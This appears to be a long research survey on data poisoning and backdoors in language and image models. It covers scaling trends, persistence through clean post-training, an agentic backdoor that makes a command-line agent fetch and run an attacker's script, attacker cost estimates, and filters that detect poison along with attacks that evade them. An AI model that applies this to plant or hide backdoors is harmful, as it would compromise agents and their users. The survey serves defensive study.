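Larger models tend to be trained on larger datasets, so the number of poisoned examples needed also depends on whether size makes a model easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, keeping the dataset size fixed at 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned harmful answers and political bias from the poisoned examples significantly faster than smaller ones.

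Only the third type of poison was a backdoor. It taught models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a particular year. Larger models again seemed more susceptible, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In one family, Gemma-2, larger models appeared less susceptible to the first two types. Excluding Gemma-2 made the backdoor trend significant after every pass but the first. Leaving out a family after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion, and Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on backdoors inconclusive but suggestive.

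Other studies disagree about how model size affects vulnerability to backdoors, and together they don't seem to support a general rule. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor an image model with one million parameters, had mixed results with five million and succeeded consistently with 30 million. But in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), larger models needed higher poisoning rates: 3% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% for one with 13 billion and 10% for one with 30 billion. Bowen and colleagues describe earlier work by Wan and colleagues in which the largest of three models was more vulnerable than the smallest to one attack and less vulnerable to another.

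### Extrapolating to frontier models

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model in the 250-document experiments was far smaller than frontier models, and that teaching a model to produce gibberish does not show that the same number of documents could teach it to steal data. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would also be nearly 40 times as large as the one used for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of it.

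If the number needed grows as slowly as it did in fine-tuning, a factor of 40 should make little difference. But 250 poisoned examples is not far above 100, which failed, and the image experiment with 75 poisoned pictures showed that a number near the threshold can stop being enough as the dataset grows. Nobody has published a test at that scale.

The attacker can compensate for the uncertainty with modest effort by adding more poisoned documents. Quadrupling the number to 1,000 would take about 770,000 attempts at the rate Graf and colleagues estimate. If the attacker instead had to maintain the 0.0035% share that 250 documents had of the smallest model's training data, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would require more than 200,000 poisoned documents and about 160 million attempts.

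## Whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data

A stranger who publishes web pages can usually poison only the pretraining data. The developer then trains the model further on smaller, better-checked datasets. If this later training reliably removed backdoors, a few poisoned pages would hardly matter, and the developer could concentrate on vetting the post-training data.

The hope is reasonable, because networks tend to forget things that later training does not use. A rare trigger could be an exception, though, and the toy calculation of how many poisoned examples an attacker needs suggests why. In that model the trigger adds $wt$ to the score, where $t$ is the size of the trigger feature and $w$ is its weight. A clean example without the trigger scores $-1$ whatever the value of $w$, so fitting it puts no pressure on $w$. Only the penalty on large weights wears the backdoor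 down. If it shrinks the weight by a small fraction $\eta$ at each step, then after $k$ steps

$$w_k = (1-\eta)^k\, w_0.$$

The trigger stops working once $w_k$ falls below $1/t$, which is 2 when $t = 0.5$. With 150 poisoned examples, the weight starts at 2.4, so a 17% fall disables the backdoor. With 500, it starts at 3.3 and has to fall by 40%.

A real network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so clean training on other subjects can also disturb a backdoor. But clean training should still remove the backdoor slowly if the data involve neither the trigger nor the attacker's chosen behaviour, and much more quickly if they involve either.

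### Sleeper Agents and the first pretraining test

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, for example by writing insecure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. However, the developers planted these backdoors themselves, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that doing so took a separate round of fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, which an outside contributor could not arrange.

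Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put each model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They tried four attacks, each on separate models.

| What the poison taught | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
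|---|---|---|
| Reply with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | In models above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a hand-written attack got from clean models |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favour one product, or a false fact, over another | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

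Safety training addresses the harmful-request backdoor most directly, since it consists largely of harmful requests with safe answers. That may be why this backdoor failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn the behaviour in the first place. The trigger did still often make the models' replies incoherent.

The gibberish attack also persisted at a much lower poisoning rate. It clearly worked at every model size with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, or about a million tokens.

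### How quickly clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues tracked the decline in Pythia models that had learned to switch from English to German on a trigger. They continued pretraining the models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell slowly from near 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison in batches, although every arrangement had worked almost perfectly at first. One backdoor weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A success rate measured straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last.

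In another run, they poisoned Pythia shortly before the end of pretraining and then finished the original schedule with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the clean training reduced it by about the same number of percentage points. The clean text also made the backdoor more precise. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused a switch to German too, but this soon became rare. That helps the attacker, because users are less likely to set off the backdoor by accident and report it.

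Clean data aimed at the backdoor's behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English, using examples that did not contain the trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. But the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants could not choose the examples so well.

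Backdoors that elicit harmful answers are an exception, because every developer trains against such answers anyway. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one planted during supervised fine-tuning by altering 0.5% of 4,500 refusal examples. Clean preference training then deactivated it at three model sizes. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for harmful requests and suggests that *Sleeper Agents* is a poor guide to what a small amount of poison can do.

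A short period of training on unrelated clean text may do very little to remove a backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors in six open models and then trained them for 20 more steps, or about 84 million tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 20 steps on clean text left the backdoors intact. When 1% of the examples contained one of the triggers followed by a normal continuation, the model learned to ignore that trigger within 20 steps.

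Removing one backdoor often stopped the model from responding to other triggers as well. For instance, removing the backdoor for German also suppressed the one for French. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that this will also remove an attacker's unknown backdoor. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, already contains harmless language-switching triggers planted for research. However, backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. This is a weakness of the proposal because an attacker who wants an agent to run a particular command also needs it to write fixed text.

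### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

In October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues published the fullest test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data. The attacker does not know the architecture, the training recipe, the rest of the data or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The attacker also does not know how the developer will format conversations or connect the finished model to tools.

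The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model read 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned and the rest came from filtered web pages. Three clean stages then turned it into an agent that works at a computer's command line:

1. supervised fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, about half of them about command-line work;
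2. preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, for safety;
3. reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The attacker wants the agent to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Since the attacker can replace the script at any time, they don't have to decide in advance what harm to do.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. The first is a rare string of characters, which the attacker must get into something the agent reads, such as a support ticket or a log file. The second is any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker need not do anything after the model is trained. The second trigger worked equally well with paths that were in none of the poisoned documents.

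The table gives the results after all three clean stages, averaged over three training runs. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests.

| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Company name in a path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Company name in a path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
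| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Preference training and reinforcement learning made little difference. For the largest model and the company-name trigger, the 32-attempt figure was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, reinforcement learning lowered it from 13.8% to 10.5%. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to tell, because before that stage the model had not learned the conversation format used in the test. The figure for the company-name trigger was only 30.2% at that point, but fine-tuning may still have weakened the backdoor without the test showing it.

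The usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and a clean one averaged 58.3%. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of runs on the rare-string tasks without the trigger.

The results for the two triggers can't be compared directly because they were tested on different tasks. Hu and colleagues tested the company name in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is a fairly natural step. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks that didn't involve downloading or installing anything. The tests without a trigger also used ordinary command-line tasks, so they don't show whether a setup request that names another company's path would set off the backdoor.

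### What one success in 32 attempts means

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This figure is a fair measure of the danger to a company whose staff send an agent hundreds of requests. For one person making one request, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate. For the largest model, that rate is 50.9% with the company name as the trigger and 1.8% with the rare string.

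If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

For $p = 2\%$ this is already 48%, so a backdoor that works 2% of the time can look like one that works about half the time.

In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs, the rare string worked on 3.96% of attempts. If every request had had that same chance per attempt, then by the formula 73% of requests would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. The backdoor must have worked fairly often on a minority of requests and almost never on the rest, so an attacker who could learn which requests were vulnerable would succeed more often than the average.

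An attacker would also need some luck with the training run. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company name, the single-attempt rate ranged from 1.5% to 25.7% across three runs with different random seeds. The range for the largest model was 37.2% to 61.8%.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

All of these figures come from poison written as ordinary prose, in which each document states the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrations, which are sample conversations where the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the command. Zhang and colleagues had used demonstrations in 2024.

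Demonstrations mostly failed. In the largest model, the 32-attempt figure for the company name was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with the stated rule. For the rare string, it was 0.0% with demonstrations and 10.5% with the stated rule. This may be surprising, since a demonstration is much closer to what the attacker wants the agent to do.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding in a certain way, and that clean post-training on thousands of conversations overwrites this habit. A stated rule is more like a piece of knowledge. Nothing in the clean data contradicts it, so it can still affect how the fine-tuned model behaves.

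Differences in format could also have contributed. The attacker doesn't know how the developer will mark the turns of a conversation, so the demonstrations used 32 other public formats, whereas prose needs no such format. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because the demonstrations in the 2024 experiments also used the wrong formats, and the models trained on them still produced gibberish after post-training. However, gibberish is a much simpler response than a specific command, and no experiment has yet varied format and behaviour separately.

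### A planted preference that larger models lost

In the agent experiments, larger models had a stronger backdoor at the end of training. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite for a different kind of poison, one without a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

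To measure the effect, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to two completions that differed only in which company they praised. The poisoned models were trained with 0.1% of tokens poisoned. The table shows how many percentage points more often they assigned the higher probability to the completion praising the attacker's company than clean models of the same size did.

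| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining shifted all the models by about the same amount, but the larger ones kept much less of the shift after fine-tuning. The estimates of how much each model kept are rough, because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. In the largest model, poison without question-and-answer markers had no effect after fine-tuning.

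The two studies differ most obviously in their triggers. A preference between companies affects answers to ordinary questions, and clean chat data contain plenty of these questions with balanced answers. The company-name path and the rare string presumably almost never occur in clean post-training data, so fewer examples counteract the backdoor.

Whether the poison demonstrates a behaviour or states it as a rule may matter just as much. Graf and colleagues used questions with answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to stated rules. In the agent experiments, demonstrations had almost no effect after post-training in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the sizes nearest to those Graf and colleagues tested. The two studies may therefore agree more closely than their main results suggest.

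Graf and colleagues' poison was also far more repetitive, with only 40 question-and-answer pairs for each pair of companies, whereas Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents. At roughly 50 tokens per pair, the 1.3-billion-parameter model must have been trained on each one about 26,000 times, and the smallest model about 1,300 times. The larger models may have learned to associate the preference closely with the wording of those 40 pairs, which would make it easier to remove by fine-tuning in another format. This is a guess, since nobody has repeated the experiment with more varied text.

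Finally, Graf and colleagues could compare the effect before and after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues could measure theirs properly only afterwards. The larger models Hu and colleagues tested may therefore have started with a much stronger backdoor and lost as large a share of it as the smaller ones did. Their results show that larger models end up more vulnerable to this attack, but not that they lose a smaller share of the backdoor.

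Other evidence on effects without a trigger is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted after both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which does not involve an attacker, tested adding text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. After identical post-training, the model trained with this added text gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained on the usual mix. But adding text about badly behaved AI also led to fewer misaligned answers than the usual mix did. The effects of pretraining text can evidently persist after post-training, though not always in the expected direction.

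### How many documents the agent backdoor needs

The 0.1% poisoning rate is about 500,000 documents averaging 200 tokens each, or 2,000 times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, mostly with the rare string. The next table shows their results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run per row. The last column uses Graf and colleagues' estimate that about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment on a web page get the comment into the training data.

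| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt | Page attempts required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% | 370 million |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 37 million |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% | 1.9 million |

The researchers attribute the higher success rate with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 to chance. The 1.4% is about 14 requests out of 1,000. The test result is probably not a fluke, because the same model never produced the command when the trigger was absent, but a single run is weak evidence that 2,500 documents would work again. Another single run, of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% over 32 attempts. Its poisoned documents were less diluted, which may have helped, but luck could also account for much of the difference.

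Hu and colleagues made five runs with 250 documents, covering both triggers and all three model sizes. The attack never succeeded after post-training in any of them.

These results leave a large gap where the attack is most dangerous. In the largest model, the company-name trigger succeeded on half of single attempts with 500,000 documents and never with 250. Nobody has tested the numbers in between, so the number an attacker would need could be close to either figure.

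If the attacker needs nearly 500,000 poisoned documents, planting them through comments would be laborious. It would take nearly 13 million comments, even ignoring the pages that have no comment section. For 2,500 documents, it would take about 64,000 comments, which is plausible for an automated campaign. Both figures probably understate the difficulty, because the comments in the inclusion test were only about a quarter as long as these poisoned documents.

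It is also unclear how many poisoned documents an attacker would need for a frontier model. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned tokens, poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token collection would take 50 million documents of this length. If it depends on the absolute number, as attacks that produce gibberish seem to, a larger collection would offer little protection, and the larger model might be easier to poison.

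### Clean data in the same training run

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor, but mixing the two in one fine-tuning run can strengthen it. In the language-model experiment by Clarke and colleagues, for example, the poison had no effect without clean examples of the same task.

The backdoor in that experiment made the model answer in German when a certain first name appeared in the prompt. The training examples contained only lists of numbers, so a reviewer looking for German text would have found none. A copy of the same model, instructed to speak German, had written the poisoned lists for users with that name. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that have no visible connection with the trait.

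The effect also occurs without hidden signals of this kind. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 600 examples in which the model called a bird by an obsolete name from an 1838 book. After training on these alone, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 8.1% of unrelated questions containing the trigger name in a 19th-century manner. When the training data also included 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users, the figure was 71.9%.

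The researchers tested whether the result came from the longer training that adding clean data requires. They trained on the poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the model still never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

A third experiment tested a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour, such as an AI gaming the test it is supposed to pass. They add an instruction that explicitly asks for the behaviour, so that the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well otherwise. When all the examples included the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. Mixing in clean examples turned the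 instruction into a trigger. When 80% of the examples were clean ones without the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of questions asked under it, while answers under a normal instruction hardly changed.

Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none. The 15.7% figure fell to 9.7% when a common set of general instructions replaced the matching clean examples, and to 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them. Still, diluting a dataset with unrelated material is not a dependable remedy. When Clarke and colleagues replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the responses.

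These experiments used two small open models, did not involve pretraining, and mostly trained only a small set of added parameters. In the few runs that trained all of a model's parameters, the German backdoor usually formed and then disappeared as training continued. It is too early to conclude that ordinary post-training strengthens backdoors from the web.

When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number-list prompts, the backdoor did not form in any of nine settings. They therefore suggest that developers who pool fine-tuning data from several suppliers remove or standardise whatever identifies a source, such as its own templates or tags, before mixing the data. They have not tested how well this works.

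## Filters that use a model's internal representations

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so a developer may prefer to remove the poisoned examples before training the final model. In the main family of filters for labelled datasets, the developer first trains a disposable model on all the data, including any poisoned examples. The developer then examines how this model represents each example, deletes the suspicious ones and trains a new model on the rest.

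A representation is the list of numbers that one of the network's layers computes from an input. In a late layer, it summarises the features the network has detected in a picture. If the first model has learned a backdoor, these numbers have to reflect the trigger somehow, because the model uses the trigger to choose the label. In the door example, the photographs labelled with the senior employee's name should form two groups, one recognised by the face and the other by the glasses.

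Looking at one class at a time also helps. The average employee has 200 clean photographs, so the 60 poisoned ones could make up about 23% of the photographs labelled with the senior employee's name.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed one of the first filters of this kind. After training the first model, the developer takes these steps for each class:

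1. Compute the representation $h(x_i)$ of every example in the class, and their mean $\bar h$.
2. Subtract the mean from each representation, and find the direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) along which the results vary most.
3. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((h(x_i) - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Remove the $1.5m$ examples with the highest scores, where $m$ is the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects in a class.

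The method relies on the poisoned examples being far from the clean ones in roughly the same direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the means of the two groups. The covariance matrix, which describes how much the representations vary in every direction, is then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

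The last term is the variation that the gap between the groups adds. If this term is large enough, $v$ points roughly from one group to the other, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Some threshold then exists such that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples score above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones score below it. The gap has to be at least 7.7 times $\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5 times $\sigma$ when 1% is, so a small amount of poison is harder to find. The filter may still work when the gap is smaller, but this isn't guaranteed.

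### An example with ten photographs

Suppose each representation consists of two numbers. The first depends on the lighting and the second on the glasses. Eight clean photographs are at $(\pm1, \pm1)$, two at each combination of signs, and two poisoned ones are at $(0, 10)$. The mean is $(0, 2)$. The first number has a variance of 0.8 and the second 16.8, so $v = (0, 1)$. The clean photographs score 1 or 9, and the poisoned ones 64. A developer who expects two poisoned photographs removes three, in this case both poisoned ones and one clean one.

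If the lighting varies more, so that the clean photographs are at $(\pm5, \pm1)$, the variance of the first number rises to 20. This is more than the second number's variance of 16.8, so $v$ becomes $(1, 0)$. Every clean photograph scores 25 and the poisoned ones score 0. The filter removes three clean photographs and keeps both poisoned ones, so the poisoned share rises from 20% to 29%.

The squared gap is 100 in both cases. The condition requires 30 in the first case, where $\sigma^2 = 1$, and 750 in the second, where $\sigma^2 = 25$.

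### Results and costs

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each class. They added 250 or 500 pictures to one class, each mislabelled and marked with a small pattern, and the resulting backdoors worked between 74% and nearly 100% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which an unpoisoned network makes the same mistake. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, too few to plant the backdoor again. The method failed on raw pixels, so it needs the learned representation.

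The developer has to guess $m$. Guessing too low leaves poison in the data, while guessing too high removes clean examples unnecessarily. The developer also doesn't know the target label, so must remove examples from every class. Allowing for 500 poisoned pictures per class means discarding 7,500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, nearly all of them clean.

The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

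### Activation Clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) divides each class into two clusters instead of scoring examples along one direction. The method compresses the last hidden layer's output to ten numbers per example, then clusters the examples with k-means, a standard algorithm.

The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train another model without the suspicious cluster and have it classify that cluster's examples. The new model gives clean examples the label they already have, but it tends to classify poisoned ones as what they really show. Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less compute. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70/30, while a class with 15% poison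 usually split 85/15.

The developer therefore doesn't need to guess the exact amount of poison. But the retraining test depends on wrong labels, so it would presumably miss clean-label poison, which a new model should classify as labelled.

In the first tests, the method sorted nearly 100% of examples correctly on handwritten digits with 10%, 15% or 33% of each class poisoned. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, or on film reviews with 10%. However, these are large shares of a class, and the datasets are fairly simple. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean representations don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture.

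### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, address the problem in the second photograph example, where ordinary variation hides the poison. Their solution is to rescale the representations so that the clean data vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean examples, the rescaled representation is

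$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu).$$

In the example, this divides the lighting number by 5. The clean photographs return to $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and the poisoned ones stand out again.

The developer doesn't know which examples are clean, so an ordinary estimate from all the data would include the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, meaning estimates that a small share of bad data can't distort much. In one test with 125 poisoned pictures, the filter found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

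The guarantee for these estimates assumes that the clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that there are enough of them. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 pictures, which is far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for representations of 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE first compresses each representation to at most about 100 numbers. It then scores each example by combining its overall distance from the centre with its distance along the directions of greatest variation. SPECTRE identifies the class most likely to be the target and removes examples only from that class, but the developer still has to guess how many examples are poisoned.

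The table shows the attack success rates after filtering and retraining when the trigger was a single pixel and the labels were wrong.

| Poisoned pictures | No filter | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, both older filters made the backdoor stronger. Hayase and colleagues attribute this, for Spectral Signatures, to the filter removing clean pictures, as in the second photograph example. Spectral Signatures also failed with 250 poisoned pictures, though it had mostly worked well with that number in the original tests. The two studies used different classes and marks, which evidently matter a lot.

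SPECTRE also did much better against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. It removed all 62 poisoned pictures in each of three versions of the attack, while clustering removed between two and five and Spectral Signatures removed none.

### Attacks that reduce the separation

All three filters assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples of the same class form separate groups in the model's representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an early exception. In its tests, Spectral Signatures flagged 135 of the 800 pictures in a class. For most pairs of classes, the flagged pictures included none of the 100 poisoned ones, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

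*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can avoid the filter of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues by changing only the data. It introduced two attacks that make a model's representations of poisoned examples much more like those of clean ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this, since the attacker would have to predict how an unknown model would represent the poison.

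In tests on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled pictures, SPECTRE was the strongest of four filters against six earlier attacks, removing at least 96% of the poison and only 0.2% of the clean pictures. Against the two new attacks, it removed 6.9% of the poison in one case and none in the other. After retraining, the first backdoor still worked 69% of the time, compared with 77% without a filter, and the second worked 95% of the time, compared with 98%. The other three filters also failed against the new attacks.

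Qi and colleagues could still see some separation between the poisoned and clean pictures when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned to find the best dividing line. A better filter might therefore detect it, but a developer can't assume that existing filters will work against an attacker who has planned for them.

### Backdoors and natural features

In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment with cats in hats, the attacker's pictures were plausible and had correct labels. The researchers argue that this is a problem for any filter, however good its statistics. Classical methods for finding bad data assume that the good data have a known form, such as a Gaussian distribution, and treat whatever doesn't fit as an outlier, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

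Two collections of labelled pictures can be identical even if an attacker added the cats in hats to one, while in the other some owners happened to dress up their cats. A filter that sees only the pictures and labels has to give the same answer for both. If it removes the cats in hats, it deletes legitimate data from the second collection, and if it keeps them, it leaves the backdoor in the first. To decide whether to remove them, the developer has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, or get information from elsewhere, such as who contributed each picture.

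*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) provides some related evidence from triggers found to work on models nobody had poisoned. When examples containing these triggers were added to sets of clean pictures, Activation Clustering did not distinguish the mixed sets from the clean ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ other examples in its training set have it. The strength of the feature is

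$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

or how much one more example helps. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed a lot, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger's strength is greater than that of any other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

Their justification is that a successful backdoor has to be strong at some point. The model gives triggered inputs the attacker's label when trained on all the poison but not when trained on none, so $g$ starts low at $g(0)$ and must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and there would be no reason to flag the weaker one. This is a reasonable rule for ranking suspicious features, but it doesn't show that the strongest feature is malicious, because in a clean dataset that feature might be the rare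 dog breed.

To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. From the results, they estimated how much each training picture affects the model's output on every other picture. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another and removed the 10% of pictures that appeared in such groups most often. Unlike the other filters, this one does not use the model's representations.

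They tried eight attacks, which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Models retrained on data cleaned by the new filter classified 83–85% of triggered pictures correctly, nearly the same as for clean pictures. With Spectral Signatures, the figure ranged from 13% to 86%. SPECTRE, despite its earlier success, raised it by at most 9 percentage points in the six cases where they ran it. The new filter reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An existing defence by Jin and colleagues, which also looks at how examples affect the model's behaviour, did slightly better against six of the eight attacks but worse against two clean-label ones.

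The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the pictures. Half of the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. But the researchers found the cause by looking at pictures they knew were poisoned, which a real developer could not do. The method also requires training 100,000 models, which rules it out for anything large.

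### Filters from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results come from *SCR*, which gets some of the extra information it needs from 30 trusted pictures per class. It takes each suspect picture's representation and subtracts the closest weighted average of the trusted representations. This removes much of the ordinary variation, such as changes in lighting. SCR then looks for remainders that point in the same direction, as they would if many pictures contained the same trigger. A large remainder is not suspicious by itself, because 30 pictures can't cover all normal variation. SCR selects any class where the shared shift is unusually large and removes the pictures that lie furthest along it, using the trusted pictures to set the cut-off. The developer doesn't have to guess how much poison there is.

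The next table shows the average share of poisoned pictures that several filters found in the same tests, which covered 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. Most attacks poisoned 1% or 5% of the data.

| Filter | What it examines | Trusted pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE (2021) | Rescaled representations | No | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
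| PSBD (2025) | Changes in predictions when parts of the network are switched off | Yes | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
| FLARE (2025) | Representations from several layers | No | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| AGPD (2025) | Gradients of the representations | Yes | 71.2% | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| SAM-Beatrix (2026) | Representations after training that amplifies the backdoor | Yes | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| SCR (2026) | What trusted pictures can't explain | Yes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

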